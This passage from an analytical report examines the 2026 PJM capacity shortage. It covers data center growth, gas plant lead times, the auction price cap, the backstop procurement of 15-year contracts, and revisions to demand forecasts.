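Even if the queue worked perfectly, proposed plants could still stall at later stages. When FERC commissioner David Rosner voted for the expedited track in June 2026, he wrote that states, electricity suppliers and developers still had to permit, finance and build the plants, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* (2026). Glen Thomas, president of the power plant owners' group P3, argued in *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (2026) that owners also need long-term contracts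 with data centers and more transmission lines.

### A gas plant and a data center begun in January 2026

Suppose that one company ordered a turbine for a large gas plant in January 2026, on the same day that another decided to build a data center. The estimates above, together with Graf's two to three years for connecting a data center, give these approximate dates:

| Step | Gas plant | Data center |
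|---|---|---|
| Decision and first orders | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Request to connect | To PJM, by April 27, 2026 | To the local utility |
| PJM's interconnection studies | September 2026 to about April 2028 | None |
| Turbine delivery | Early 2030 to early 2031 | None |
| Start of operation | Early 2031 to early 2033 | Early 2028 to early 2029 |

The data center would open two to five years before the plant and depend on existing power plants in the meantime. If the first company waited for its agreement in 2028 before ordering the turbine, the plant would probably open between 2033 and 2035.

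The data center's dates are also uncertain. It may have to wait for transformers or new power lines, and it may take years to reach its full demand. Either delay would narrow the gap between the data center's demand and the plant's opening, but the plant would not open any sooner.

Some power projects can move faster. The two ENGIE batteries should open in mid-2029 if they keep to PJM's schedule, only a few months after the later of the data center dates. P3 also lists two gas plants in and around New Albany, Ohio. Construction of the 216-megawatt plant in New Albany was planned to start in late 2025, with an opening in 2027. The 400-megawatt Socrates plant nearby was already under construction and due to open in 2026. The two gas plants' combined capacity of 616 megawatts is less than the demand of a single 1,000-megawatt data center.

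## Prices, contracts or the pace of connection: the dispute over the root cause

PJM, power plant owners and consumer advocates agree that capacity is short, but they disagree about why high prices have brought in so little new capacity. PJM thinks the auction guarantees income for too short a time to finance a power plant. Opponents of the price cap think regulators have not let prices rise far enough. Consumer advocates and the market monitor think data centers are connecting faster than anyone could build plants for them, so higher prices mostly enrich the owners of existing plants.

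The speed of data center growth best explains why the shortage appeared when it did. The reason investors are holding back is less clear. The first direct test of PJM's explanation, an offer of contracts lasting up to 15 years, will not begin before March 2027.

### PJM's explanation

In January 2026, PJM's board asked its staff whether the assumptions behind the capacity auction still held. The staff answered on May 6 with the report *Powering Reliability Through Market Design*, which Graf presented to members two weeks later.

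The argument starts with financing. A plant has to earn back its cost over decades, but the auction sets its capacity price for only one year. At $325 per megawatt-day, roughly the level of the price cap, 1,000 megawatts of accredited capacity earn about $119 million a year. Building that much gas capacity costs more than $2 billion, based on the recent estimates Lahvis and colleagues cite of $2,000 per kilowatt or more. One auction therefore guarantees less than 6% of the cost. Investors have to guess future capacity prices and what the plant will earn from selling energy.

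Investors used to accept that risk, when demand grew slowly and plants were quicker to build. Since then, according to Graf, the cost of a combined-cycle plant, which uses the waste heat from its gas turbines to make more power, has roughly doubled. The cost of a simpler combustion turbine has risen by more than 50%. Investors also now want far more certainty about long-term income. PJM (2026) attributes this partly to repeated changes in state and federal policy.

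The price a new plant needs in its first year depends heavily on the prices its investors expect later. Suppose a plant needs an average of $350 per megawatt-day over 20 years, ignoring interest. If its investors expect $325 in every year after the first, they need $825 in the first year. If they expect only $250, they need $2,250. In a more careful estimate for the 2028/2029 auction, the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, found that investors who expected cheaper plants to set prices later would need between $633 and $3,040 to build now, according to Lahvis and colleagues. A long contract at a moderate price would avoid the need for such an extreme price in one year.

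PJM also thinks that high prices end up deterring the investment they are meant to attract, which it calls a "credibility trap". The auction's designers assumed that long-term contracts would protect most customers from sudden price increases, but retail suppliers never consistently signed them. When the auction price jumped, much of the increase soon reached household bills. In New Jersey, the average bill rose by 17% to 20% in 2025, partly because of capacity prices. Voters complained and politicians demanded a price cap. Investors then concluded that governments would step in whenever prices rose, so they expected to earn less from a shortage and held back investment, which prolongs the shortage and the high prices. Graf expects the market to need about a decade to recover.

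The report describes three possible reforms without recommending one:

- Retail suppliers would have to cover most of their demand with long-term contracts before each auction, or PJM would buy long-term capacity for them. Graf thinks this would take two to four years.
- Some customers would get less reliable service while capacity is short, starting with new data centers that have not brought their own supply.
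- Plants would earn more from energy and less from capacity. Energy prices would rise much higher in emergencies, and long-term energy contracts would protect customers. This would take about ten years.

The credibility trap is a plausible account of the period since 2024, but it cannot explain why so few gas plants opened in 2024 and 2025. Their developers would have had to commit years earlier, when capacity prices were low and nobody was proposing a cap. One-year prices also didn't stop developers in the 2010s, when much lower prices attracted far more new plants. PJM's explanation therefore depends on its claim that costs and risks have since changed. The cost estimates support that claim, but they don't measure how much investors fear political intervention.

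Investors also had reasons to distrust the rules long before the cap. In a statement on the cap, FERC commissioner David Rosner (2026) traced the trouble to a 2016 complaint that led FERC to order PJM to delay its auctions. He wrote that PJM has been "in a constant state of triage" ever since, running auctions in quick succession while rewriting their rules.

Some critics would drop the long notice period. Howland (2026), in *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*, reported that Exelon, which owns several utilities in the region, had asked FERC in November to order a "prompt" auction, held shortly before the delivery year, when PJM could use a more accurate demand forecast. If a one-year price cannot finance a plant anyway, developers would lose little from the shorter notice. But PJM has warned against returning to something like its pre-2007 daily market, which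 gave developers too little reason to build.

### Does the price cap block investment?

The cap began when Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania filed a complaint in December 2024, arguing that the auction was producing unreasonable prices. The resulting settlement, which FERC accepted in April 2025, kept prices between about $175 and $325 for two auctions. In February 2026 PJM asked to extend both limits to the auctions for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030, and FERC agreed in April.

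According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026), PJM argued that prices under the cap would still encourage owners to keep existing plants open, without making customers pay more than necessary. PJM also acknowledged that permits, slow equipment deliveries and its own connection process were keeping high prices from producing new plants in time. Less than three months later, PJM's report named political intervention as a reason investors were staying away, although PJM had itself requested the latest intervention. The two positions are compatible if the cap is a temporary measure until PJM prepares something better, but investors could reasonably wonder how long it will last.

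Opponents of the extension argued that a shortage is exactly when prices should reach the top of the demand curve. Construction cost estimates partly support them. Brattle calculated how much a new gas plant would need from the capacity market after subtracting its energy earnings. Its lower estimates ranged from under $200 to just over $350 per megawatt-day, and its higher ones from nearly $400 to more than $500. The cap would therefore be enough for some plants under favorable assumptions but too low for most under unfavorable ones. Lahvis and colleagues also compare the cap with revenue requirements of $663 for a combustion turbine and $813 for a combined-cycle plant, but this exaggerates the gap because those figures include costs that energy sales would cover.

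PJM is prepared to pay new plants an average of up to $555 in its 15-year contracts, about 70% more than the price cap in its auction. It evidently expects some of them to need more than the cap allows.

The governors and consumer advocates reply that raising the auction price is a very expensive way to help new plants, because every accepted seller receives the same price. The Natural Resources Defense Council estimated in October 2025 that only 7% of a projected $163 billion in capacity payments through 2033 would go to new supply. The rest would go to existing plants, most of which would run anyway. Higher capacity prices have led some owners to cancel planned closures of old plants, but a price of $325 is already a strong reason to keep them open.

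Shapiro's office estimated that the cap would save customers $18 billion in its first two auctions and $27 billion in the next two. The market monitor's estimates for the first two total about $13 billion. Either figure would be too high if uncapped prices would have attracted enough plants to lower later prices.

PJM simulated the December 2025 auction without the price cap and found that removing it would have added only about 800 megawatts. The simulation could not include developers who had stayed away because of the cap, so it does not settle whether the cap is holding back new supply.

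The cap's dates are a stronger reason to doubt that it caused the present shortage. It first applied in July 2025, too late to stop a large gas plant from opening before about 2029. It is due to end in May 2030, and a gas plant begun in January 2026 would probably open in 2031 or later, too late to sell capacity under the present cap. The cap could still discourage the plant's investors by making them expect another one, which is PJM's point about credibility.

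Developers are still interested in building plants. The wave of applications for new gas plants came in April 2026, the same month FERC extended the cap, but applications are only weak evidence that the cap does no harm.

Rosner voted to extend the cap but accepted part of the opponents' case. He wrote that price signals "cannot do the job alone", because states control siting and much of the power purchasing. But he warned that extending the cap without changing market rules and state permitting would make PJM's situation harder.

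### The consumer advocates' explanation

Pennsylvania's Office of Consumer Advocate, which represents the state's utility customers, rejected PJM's diagnosis at a workshop in July 2026. Its presentation, *Revisiting Root Causes and Their Implications* (Felder and El Atieh, 2026), argued that the root cause was PJM's effort to accommodate data centers' requests to connect huge amounts of demand very quickly, not wholesale prices, a lack of long-term contracts, or politicians' reluctance to accept high prices. Felder and El Atieh described their remarks as preliminary.

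Felder and El Atieh accept that prices have risen for a reason, but object that "higher prices will not solve the problem" because of timing. If no one can build a plant in less than four years, a higher price today cannot produce one by next summer. It can only move money from customers to the owners of existing plants. Felder and El Atieh add that PJM's report never demonstrates that higher prices and longer contracts would bring in enough supply.

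They also do not think it is unusual for a market to need something besides price. In industries with large fixed costs, such as mining and manufacturing, buyers often wait for delivery no matter how much they are willing to pay. Utilities have long managed new demand by making customers wait in a queue or accept interruptions until the equipment is ready. When natural gas runs short, households have priority over customers who can switch to another fuel.

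According to Lahvis and colleagues, the market monitor calculated that adding data centers to the forecast for the 2026/2027 auction raised total charges by 82% but the amount of capacity PJM bought by only 0.7%. This estimate, like the monitor's others, excludes any plants that the higher prices might attract years later.

Felder and El Atieh also point out that the cap does not apply to private contracts. A data center company can already promise a new plant a fixed price for 15 or 20 years, at any level the two sides agree on. If a lack of contracts were the only obstacle, some of the world's richest companies could have removed it without PJM's help.

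One reason data centers have not signed contracts for new plants may be that all customers share a shortage, so a data center gains little extra reliability by paying for a plant. It can therefore be true both that data centers are growing too fast for the grid and that the rules give them too little reason to sign the contracts that would help it catch up.

The advocates proposed two alternatives. Data centers could wait to connect until the plants and power lines they need are ready, or connect earlier and lose power before households do in a shortage. Both plans include long-term contracts between data centers and suppliers. The advocates and PJM therefore disagree less about whether contracts are useful than about who should sign them and bear the risk. Felder and El Atieh worry that contracts signed on behalf of all customers would lock in today's high prices for many years.

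New Jersey's investigation, published in August 2026, fell between the two positions. Lahvis and colleagues largely agreed with PJM that one-year prices were not attracting enough investment, and they recommended limited long-term contracting alongside the auction. But they identified data centers as the main cause of the risk and wanted them, rather than existing customers, to pay for the new supply.

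They also thought governments had a legitimate reason to limit prices that could not get plants built in time, whereas PJM treats such political intervention as part of the trap. PJM now proposes to offer 15-year contracts itself, the same length as those in New Jersey's 2011 law.

### The market monitor's complaint

The market monitor tried to make PJM slow the pace of connection. Days after PJM's members failed to agree on rules for connecting data centers, the monitor filed a complaint with FERC on November 25, 2025 (Monitoring Analytics, 2025). It asked FERC to rule that PJM could add large new data centers only when it had enough power lines and capacity to serve them reliably. Until then, data centers would wait in a queue unless they brought their own new supply, Utility Dive reported.

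*Grid Watchdog Wants PJM to Have Authority to Reject Data Centers* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the monitor objected to PJM's proposal to connect data centers even though this would at times require blackouts for them or other customers. The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate (2026) and advocates from Illinois, Maryland, Delaware and Ohio called the complaint "timely and necessary".

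PJM had already told its members that it did not think it had the authority to refuse a connection, according to Advanced Energy United. Other opponents argued that a ruling would interfere with FERC's work on national rules for connecting large loads.

FERC rejected the complaint on March 23, 2026. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026), the commission found that the monitor had not shown that PJM's lack of authority to refuse data centers made its rules unjust or unreasonable. The New York State Reliability Council's summary, *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026), reports that the vote was unanimous.

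The monitor lost on a legal question that does not affect its economic argument. FERC could find that PJM has no duty to turn data centers away even if their rapid arrival is the main cause of the shortage. But the decision left PJM without the most direct way to find out whether slower connections would close the gap. FERC also rejected PJM's later plan to let data centers connect on condition that they lose power first. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reported in October that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory.

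### The backstop procurement

PJM's explanation is easier to test, because PJM can offer long contracts and see whether developers accept them. It plans to do roughly this in the backstop procurement, a one-time purchase of new capacity outside the regular auction.

The idea gained political support on January 16, 2026, when the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of all 13 PJM states published a joint statement of principles. They urged PJM to offer new plants revenue commitments of up to 15 years. They proposed charging the cost to the retail suppliers of data centers that had neither obtained new capacity nor agreed to have their power cut in a shortage. The states promised to protect households from these costs.

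PJM's board ordered the procurement the same day. It also decided that new data centers should bring their own capacity or accept less reliable service, asked members whether to extend the price cap, and started the review that produced the May report. The board did not wait for the third large shortfall that would have triggered a backstop under existing rules. But it did not want PJM to become a permanent buyer of long-term capacity and called the purchase a "transitional measure", according to Energy-Storage.news' *The urgency is real*.

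PJM first planned to hold the procurement in April 2027, Aurora Energy Research (2026) reported, although the White House had asked for it by September 2026. FERC's commissioners criticized the late date at their April meeting, according to Energy Central's *PJM Continues Grasping at Straws on Reliability Shortfalls, Co-Located AI Generation*. PJM then moved the procurement up to September 2026 and gave winning plants an extra year to open.

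Industry submitted roughly 450 responses before PJM filed its plan, which show that companies were interested but not how much capacity they would build or at what price. Felder and El Atieh asked PJM to publish what suppliers and large loads had told its consultant, Charles River Associates, about the terms they wanted. That information could help show whether contract length, price or something else was holding them back.

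PJM's members gave the required two-thirds majority to only one design, a joint proposal from utilities and the Data Center Coalition. Under that proposal, retail suppliers would have bid for the capacity they wanted to buy for new large loads, and their bids would have determined how much was bought. The board chose a fixed target instead. This should guarantee a buyer for new plants, but it will provide less evidence of whether data centers' suppliers want long-term contracts voluntarily.

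#### How the contracts would work

PJM filed the plan with FERC on July 31. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets out the main terms:

| Feature | July 2026 plan |
|---|---|
| Target | 6,831 MW, the shortfall in the July 2026 auction, minus new supply that large loads or utilities arrange separately |
| Length | Up to 15 years |
| Price limit | An average of $555 per megawatt-day, weighted by the size of each project |
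| Who can sell | New power plants, new demand response and new small local resources |
| Deadline to start operating | June 1, 2032 |
| Order of selection | Earliest delivery year and lowest cost |
| Penalty | Charges for up to three delivery years if a seller fails to deliver, unless late grid upgrades are the only reason |

Aurora Energy Research reported that the procurement would use contracts for difference. A plant would sell its capacity in the regular auction, and the contract would make up the difference between the auction price and a fixed price. With a fixed price of $555 and an auction price of $325, the plant would receive an extra $230. In most such contracts, the seller pays money back when the market price rises above the fixed price.

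If PJM bought all 6,831 megawatts at $555, the plants would receive about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years. At an auction price of $325, about $570 million of the yearly total would be payments above the auction price. Raising the price for every plant in the auction would cost much more, so the main economic advantage of a separate purchase is its lower cost. The disadvantage is that customers would still owe the money if the data centers never came.

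PJM is also trying to match large loads directly with companies that want to build plants. Each private contract would reduce the target so that PJM did not buy the same capacity twice. Lahvis and colleagues prefer these contracts because the data centers themselves would bear the risk of closing early or never opening.

#### Who would pay

PJM would first divide the cost among the utilities' areas by how much each contributed to expected growth. Retail suppliers in each area would then pay a share. PJM wants new large loads to pay the cost, but it does not set retail rates. Under the July plan, states and utilities had to decide how to assign the charges to large loads. If they did not, PJM could spread the cost among suppliers according to their customers' share of peak demand, and households would pay part of it. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet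 capacity shortfall* that PJM acknowledged the plan's success depended on states protecting retail customers.

FERC accepted the plan on September 29, the day before PJM was due to start taking offers, but suspended it for five months, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* (2026). FERC wanted to examine how PJM would divide the cost, what utilities would owe if they left PJM, and how much financial security retail suppliers would have to provide. It encouraged PJM to file a new proposal instead of going through a long hearing. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, criticized the PJM "mess," according to the headline of Howland (2026).

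PJM (2026) filed a revised plan on October 29. It would accept offers from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and announce the results on May 10, slightly later than the date criticized in April. The contract length and price limit are unchanged. Costs would now depend on the growth in large loads between the actual summer peak of 2026 and the forecast for 2028/2029, and utilities would have to report only growth they considered firm. A retail supplier that left PJM would still have to pay its share for the rest of the contract. PJM also lowered the security that suppliers must provide and removed an exemption for some municipal and cooperative utilities.

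PJM will recalculate the target before the purchase. Analysts at Jefferies, an investment bank, thought the target could fall to as little as 630 megawatts because utilities had lowered their forecasts, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

| Observation | Explanation it would support | Does it exist? |
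|---|---|---|
| Developers offer plenty of new capacity for 15 years at $555 or less | A lack of long-term income was holding them back | No, results are due in May 2027 |
| Offers from new plants rise sharply once the cap ends | The cap was discouraging investment | No, the auction for 2030/2031 would be the earliest test |
| Utilities with more certain income can open new gas plants much sooner | Financing causes more delay than equipment | Partly, and their plans suggest otherwise |
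| Data centers sign many more contracts with new plants once they have to bring supply or lose power first | Sharing shortages equally gave them too little reason to sign | No, FERC rejected PJM's region-wide rule |
| The shortage shrinks when data centers arrive later, without new plants | Demand was arriving too fast | Partly, in revised forecasts |

The backstop will be an imperfect test. If developers offer little, the reason could be that $555 is too low, that they cannot get turbines, or that they doubt PJM will keep to its rules. If they offer a lot, they might have built some of the plants anyway. A small target would limit how much PJM buys, but the offers would still be informative if PJM published their total size and prices, including those it turned down.

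Utilities outside the capacity auction provide some evidence of what long contracts can achieve. Many own power plants and can recover approved costs from their customers over decades, so they already have much of the certainty that PJM wants to give developers. In 2025 GridLab, a research group, examined such utilities' plans and found that new combined-cycle plants often could not open until at least 2030, according to Lahvis and colleagues. Secure income had evidently not removed the wait for equipment.

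Manufacturers worldwide had orders for about 110,000 megawatts of gas turbines at the end of 2025 but could build only 60,000 to 70,000, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate that Lahvis and colleagues cite. Manufacturers are expanding cautiously because they fear demand will not last. A 15-year contract might help a developer in PJM outbid one elsewhere for a turbine, or persuade a manufacturer to expand, but neither would produce many more gas plants before 2030. Contracts could bring in batteries sooner than gas plants, and PJM's preference for early delivery dates would favor batteries.

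## Demand forecasts and their revisions

PJM has to buy capacity before it knows how many data centers will open, so the size of any shortage depends on its demand forecast. In January 2026 PJM lowered its forecast of the summer 2027 peak by 4,400 megawatts. In the autumn, utilities lowered the data center figures that will go into the next forecast, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think this could remove most of the shortfall in the July 2026 auction. PJM still expects demand to grow steeply, but later with each revision.

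### How PJM makes its forecast

PJM begins its forecast with a statistical model of electricity use, based on the weather, the economy, and customers' equipment, solar panels and electric vehicles (PJM, 2026). This method works well for changes that build up slowly across millions of customers, such as more efficient lighting. It cannot predict a data center, because one company can decide to add 1,000 megawatts at a single site regardless of the local economy.

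PJM asks utilities every July which large customers they expect. Utilities reply in September, and PJM reviews their figures in the autumn and adds the demand it accepts to its model's forecast. It publishes the full forecast in January. The 2026 forecast includes added data center demand in 14 utility areas, according to a list from the American Public Power Association.

PJM also tries to avoid counting growth twice. For the 2026 forecast, Duke Energy asked PJM to add manufacturing demand, and Exelon asked it to add an electric vehicle battery factory in northern Illinois. PJM left both out because its economic data already covered industrial growth, according to *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), a presentation by PJM forecaster Mooney.

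### Why requests are not forecasts

The January 2026 coverage reported that developers had asked Dominion Energy for more than 40,000 megawatts, about a quarter of the peak demand PJM forecasts for its whole region in 2028. Dominion expects far less. The large-load demand it submitted to PJM for the 2026 forecast never exceeds 17,500 megawatts and is no more than the total for projects with signed contracts.

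One reason for the difference is that developers apply to several utilities while they look for a site. Altoona Mirror's *Pa. power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) calls the extra applications "ghost projects". Some applicants are speculators who buy land hoping to sell the project to a data center company. *Insufficient Data Center Load Forecasting Likely a Big Part of PJM's Problem* (Kelly-Detwiler, 2025) cites a former senior director at Google who thought there could be five to ten times as many requests as data centers built. That is one person's estimate, but applying in several places costs little compared with building in the wrong one.

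PJM has no interconnection queue for data centers, so no single list would show that a developer had applied to several utilities for the same project. Each utility sees its own applications and may not know about those filed with others.

A data center that opens also draws less power than its developer requested and takes years to reach full demand. For the 2026 forecast, PJM assumed that data centers would use 70% of the requested capacity, unless the utility had evidence for another figure, and would take at least three years to reach that level.

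PJM then divided the projects by how firmly the customer and utility had committed to them. A "firm" project has either an electric service obligation, under which the utility has agreed to supply the customer, or a construction commitment. PJM's *Load Adjustment Request Implementation* says a construction commitment can show that the necessary work is in the utility's spending plan. Only firm projects could affect the capacity auctions. For most utilities, PJM counted none of the other projects' demand before 2030 and half of it afterward, then reduced that half further to fit projections of national data center growth.

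Suppose a developer wants one 1,000-megawatt data center and applies to utilities in Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania. Together, the utilities receive requests for 3,000 megawatts. If the developer signs a contract in Ohio, PJM counts up to 700 megawatts there and nothing in the other two states before 2030. But if the other applications stay open, PJM could count another 350 megawatts in each of those two states after 2030, before the reduction for national trends. The long-term forecast could then include up to 1,400 megawatts for a data center that will use 700.

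PJM changed its rules in June 2026 to catch more of these duplicates. According to a presentation on the changes to PJM's *Manual 19* (2026), utilities must ask customers without firm commitments whether they have applied elsewhere, inside or outside PJM. If the developer in the example reports three applications for one data center, PJM can count a third of the demand at each site, or more at the site where the project is furthest along. If a utility reports a likely duplicate but not its size, PJM removes the request. The rule still depends on developers answering honestly, because utilities have few ways to check their answers.

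State regulators can now comment on each utility's figures, and PJM has hired Charles River Associates to make a separate data center forecast. PJM replaces a utility's total with the consultant's figures if it is above the consultant's range, but lets the utility keep a total that is below the range. This makes it easier for a review to lower a forecast than to raise one, so some of the next reduction could come from the rules rather than from weaker demand.

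### The 2025 and 2026 forecasts

PJM published its 2026 forecast on January 14, 2026. The table compares the summer peaks in that forecast, in megawatts, with those in the forecast from a year earlier.

| Summer | 2025 forecast | 2026 forecast | Change | Data centers in the 2025 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 159,300 | about 156,800 | −2,500 | 11,993 (8%) |
| 2027 | about 164,600 | about 160,200 | −4,400 | 17,071 (10%) |
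| 2028 | – | 165,954 | – | – |
| 2029 | – | about 171,900 | – | – |
| 2035 | 209,900 | – | – | – |

The changes come from *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. The data center figures come from the market monitor. The approximate peaks are calculated from the changes and PJM's auction documents.

The 2026 forecast delays growth more than it reduces it. In the 2025 forecast, demand reached 164,600 megawatts in summer 2027. In the 2026 forecast, it reaches that level about nine months later and then grows roughly 3.6% a year. The new forecast is lower through 2032, but Power Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory* reports that PJM still expects large increases in the long run.

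PJM's requirement for evidence of commitment, which R Street credits for the reduction, explains only part of it. Of the changes PJM listed for summer 2026, large loads lowered the forecast by 0.7%, economic assumptions by 0.5% and electric vehicles by 0.1%, according to Utility Dive. Almost half of the listed reduction therefore came from factors other than data centers. Jefferies analysts said at the time that the revisions did not mean demand was weakening.

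Data centers still account for most of the growth PJM expects. Mooney's review supported an increase of up to about 30,000 megawatts in data center demand between 2025 and 2030. PJM's region had about 40% of the country's data centers in 2025, and its share might rise, given the number of firm projects. The growth is also spreading to more utility areas. One area, almost certainly Dominion's, had 67% of PJM's data center demand in 2025 but would have 36% in 2030.

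#### The growth rate of 4.8%

The January articles said PJM expected demand to grow 4.8% a year for ten years. They appeared the day before PJM released its 2026 forecast, so the figure probably came from the 2025 one. But in that forecast the summer peak grew by only 3.1% a year.

The 4.8% figure most likely refers to total electricity use over a year. Modo Energy, a research firm, points out that yearly use rises much faster than the summer peak because data centers run day and night. They add as much demand at 3 a.m. in April as on a hot July afternoon, when everyone else's demand is highest.

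Blackout risk depends on demand in the hours when supply is tightest, not on the yearly total. Over ten years, growth of 4.8% a year would raise total demand by 60%, while growth of 3.1% a year would raise peak demand by 36%. Applied to the 2025 peak, the higher rate would give about 246,000 megawatts in 2035, 36,000 more than PJM forecast. Mistaking 4.8% for the growth rate of peak demand would therefore lead to a large overestimate of how many plants PJM needs.

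### How forecasts have compared with actual demand

Electricity use grew in 2025 at nearly the rate PJM had forecast for the summer peak, but the actual peak was well above the forecast. RTO Insider's *PJM Exceeds Forecast Summer Peak Load During June Heat Wave* reports a preliminary peak of more than 160,000 megawatts, compared with a forecast of 154,000.

PJM's main forecast assumes typical summer weather, so a severe heat wave is a more likely reason for the gap of at least 6,000 megawatts than a sudden increase in data centers. The gap was larger than a year of expected growth. Even if PJM forecasts data center demand perfectly, an unusually hot day can push total demand far above its forecast.

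Total demand is little help in judging whether PJM has forecast data center demand correctly. The *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026), published in May, is PJM's first comparison of the large-load figures in past forecasts with actual demand. It covers summer 2025, and PJM plans to repeat the comparison every year. According to Boyd's *Data Center Accuracy Report* (2026), a presentation by a PJM analyst, the utilities that submit the forecasts also supply the data on actual demand.

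The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's utility customers, had asked for closer scrutiny in October 2025. It warned in *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025) that the requests would impose "massive costs" on customers, and asked PJM to review them by the same rules in every area. In *Questions for PJM Subject Matter Experts* (2026), Philip Sussler of the same office welcomed the accuracy report as an improvement on earlier practice. But one summer is a weak test, since most of the disputed demand is not due until later in the decade.

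Customers can pay for forecast errors long before anyone can measure them. According to Kelly-Detwiler, the market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the July 2024 auction's cost to data centers, including about $7.7 billion to those that were forecast but not yet operating.

### A projected shortfall of 50,000 to 60,000 megawatts

In its June 2026 proposal for the backstop procurement, PJM projected a possible capacity shortfall of 50,000 to 60,000 megawatts within the next decade. It attributed the shortfall mainly to large loads and partly to ordinary demand growth. The projected shortfall is seven to nine times the shortfall in the July 2026 auction.

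A rough calculation suggests that PJM reached this figure by assuming very little new supply. Its 2025 forecast put peak demand in 2035 at 209,900 megawatts. At the ratio of capacity to peak demand that PJM adopted for 2029/2030, serving that peak would require about 194,000 megawatts of accredited capacity. PJM secured 149,182 megawatts for 2028/2029, so it would be about 45,000 megawatts short in 2035 if supply didn't grow. Another two or three years of demand growth, or some plant closures, would bring the gap to 50,000 megawatts or more.

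A gap as large as the projected one is unlikely to open, because prices, regulators and data center companies would respond first. The projection is therefore best understood as an estimate of how much capacity developers need to add, or how much demand has to wait. The same caution applies to the study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator that DiGangi describes, which found a severe risk by 2030 if data centers keep growing as forecast.

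### The autumn 2026 cuts

On September 29, 2026, twelve utilities presented their large-load figures for PJM's 2027 forecast. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) reports that the utilities had to include each project's contract status and ask their customers about duplicate applications. Five weeks later, Howland reported that utilities had lowered their forecasts and that Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts in the backstop procurement.

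PJM has not confirmed that number. In its October 29 filing, PJM still described the shortfall as about 6,800 megawatts but said it would recalculate it with newer information. PJM plans to set the final target on April 28, 2027.

If lower demand explains the whole change, Jefferies' estimate implies a summer 2028 peak about 6,600 megawatts below PJM's January forecast. The difference is 4%, or slightly more than one year of growth. The analysts also used the words "as little as", so they were describing the low end of a range.

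The cuts have several plausible causes. Stricter rules probably led utilities to drop projects without contracts, as they had for the 2026 forecast. Shortages may also be delaying real projects. In December 2025 Stu Bresler, PJM's chief operating officer, said PJM wanted more evidence of how quickly companies could build data centers when chips, electronics and specialized workers were scarce (Behr, 2026, *PJM to ratchet down projected AI power demand for eastern US*). In August 2026 Charles River Associates named copper and gas turbines as other possible constraints (S&P Global, 2026, *Gas turbine, copper supply seen as near-term data center constraints in PJM*).

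Utilities may also have a new reason to forecast cautiously. PJM plans to divide the cost of the backstop among their areas according to how much large-load demand each expects to add, so a utility that reports less growth would reduce its customers' share. Utilities had much less reason to be careful when customers across the region shared the cost of an inflated forecast.

Removing duplicate requests from the forecast permanently reduces the shortage, because those requests were never going to become demand. Chip delays only postpone demand, since the data centers will still need power when the chips arrive. PJM should be better able to distinguish between the two when it publishes its 2027 forecast in January, after reviewing the utilities' contracts and the consultant's findings.

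### How far the revisions weaken the January warnings

The revisions considerably weaken the claim that a shortage was imminent. Bresler had said in December that the forecast for the year beginning in mid-2027 would be "appreciably lower", and PJM published the new numbers a day after the first summaries of the Wall Street Journal's report. If PJM had used the new forecast in its December 2025 auction, the shortfall would have been about 2,500 megawatts instead of 6,600.

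R Street went further: it thought the 2027/2028 deficit could become a surplus and questioned whether there was a crisis at all. But lower demand would have removed only about 60% of that deficit, so a surplus would also have required more supply or a lower reserve target. In July 2026, using the reduced forecast, PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts short for 2028/2029.

The autumn cuts would make a bigger difference if they last. With the same power plants and a peak 6,600 megawatts lower, PJM's reserve margin for 2028/2029 would be about 19.5% instead of 14.7%, just short of its 20% target. The risk of load-shedding that year would then be close to what PJM normally plans for, although extreme weather could still cause a shortage.

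The revisions weaken the warning that PJM needs more power plants much less. At the growth rates in the 2026 forecast, a cut of 6,600 megawatts delays the problem by little more than a year. That could be enough time to bring some batteries online, but a gas plant takes five to seven years. Demand is also rising now. *PJM Winter Outlook* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026), published in November, forecast a record winter peak of about 147,500 megawatts and said PJM's reserves were still shrinking because demand was growing faster than supply.

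Forecasts could also become too low. PJM's forecasts for the years its auctions cover now leave out projects without firm commitments, but some of their developers may sign contracts and build quickly. Data centers can open in two or three years, so PJM would have little time to find more supply for them.

### The dispute over the December 2026 auction

PJM's next capacity auction, for 2029/2030, is scheduled for December 9, 2026. The auction's demand figures predate the autumn cuts. PJM was in a similar position a year earlier, when it held an auction the same month Bresler said the forecast would fall.

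On November 18, consumer advocates asked PJM to delay the auction. The market monitor also wanted a delay until PJM had removed data centers from the forecast. They argued that going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily, Howland reported.

PJM's board refused. Its chairwoman, Paula Conboy, wrote that PJM had set the date in November 2024 and that a delay just before the auction "would be disruptive to the markets as a whole". She also argued that the price cap protected customers and that removing data centers could leave PJM with less capacity and a less reliable grid.

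On November 27, advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio asked FERC to delay PJM's capacity auction, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). They also asked for a separate auction in which data center companies would pay for the capacity they need. They wanted a quick decision because FERC might not be able to reverse the auction results or order refunds later. The office of Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, supported them.

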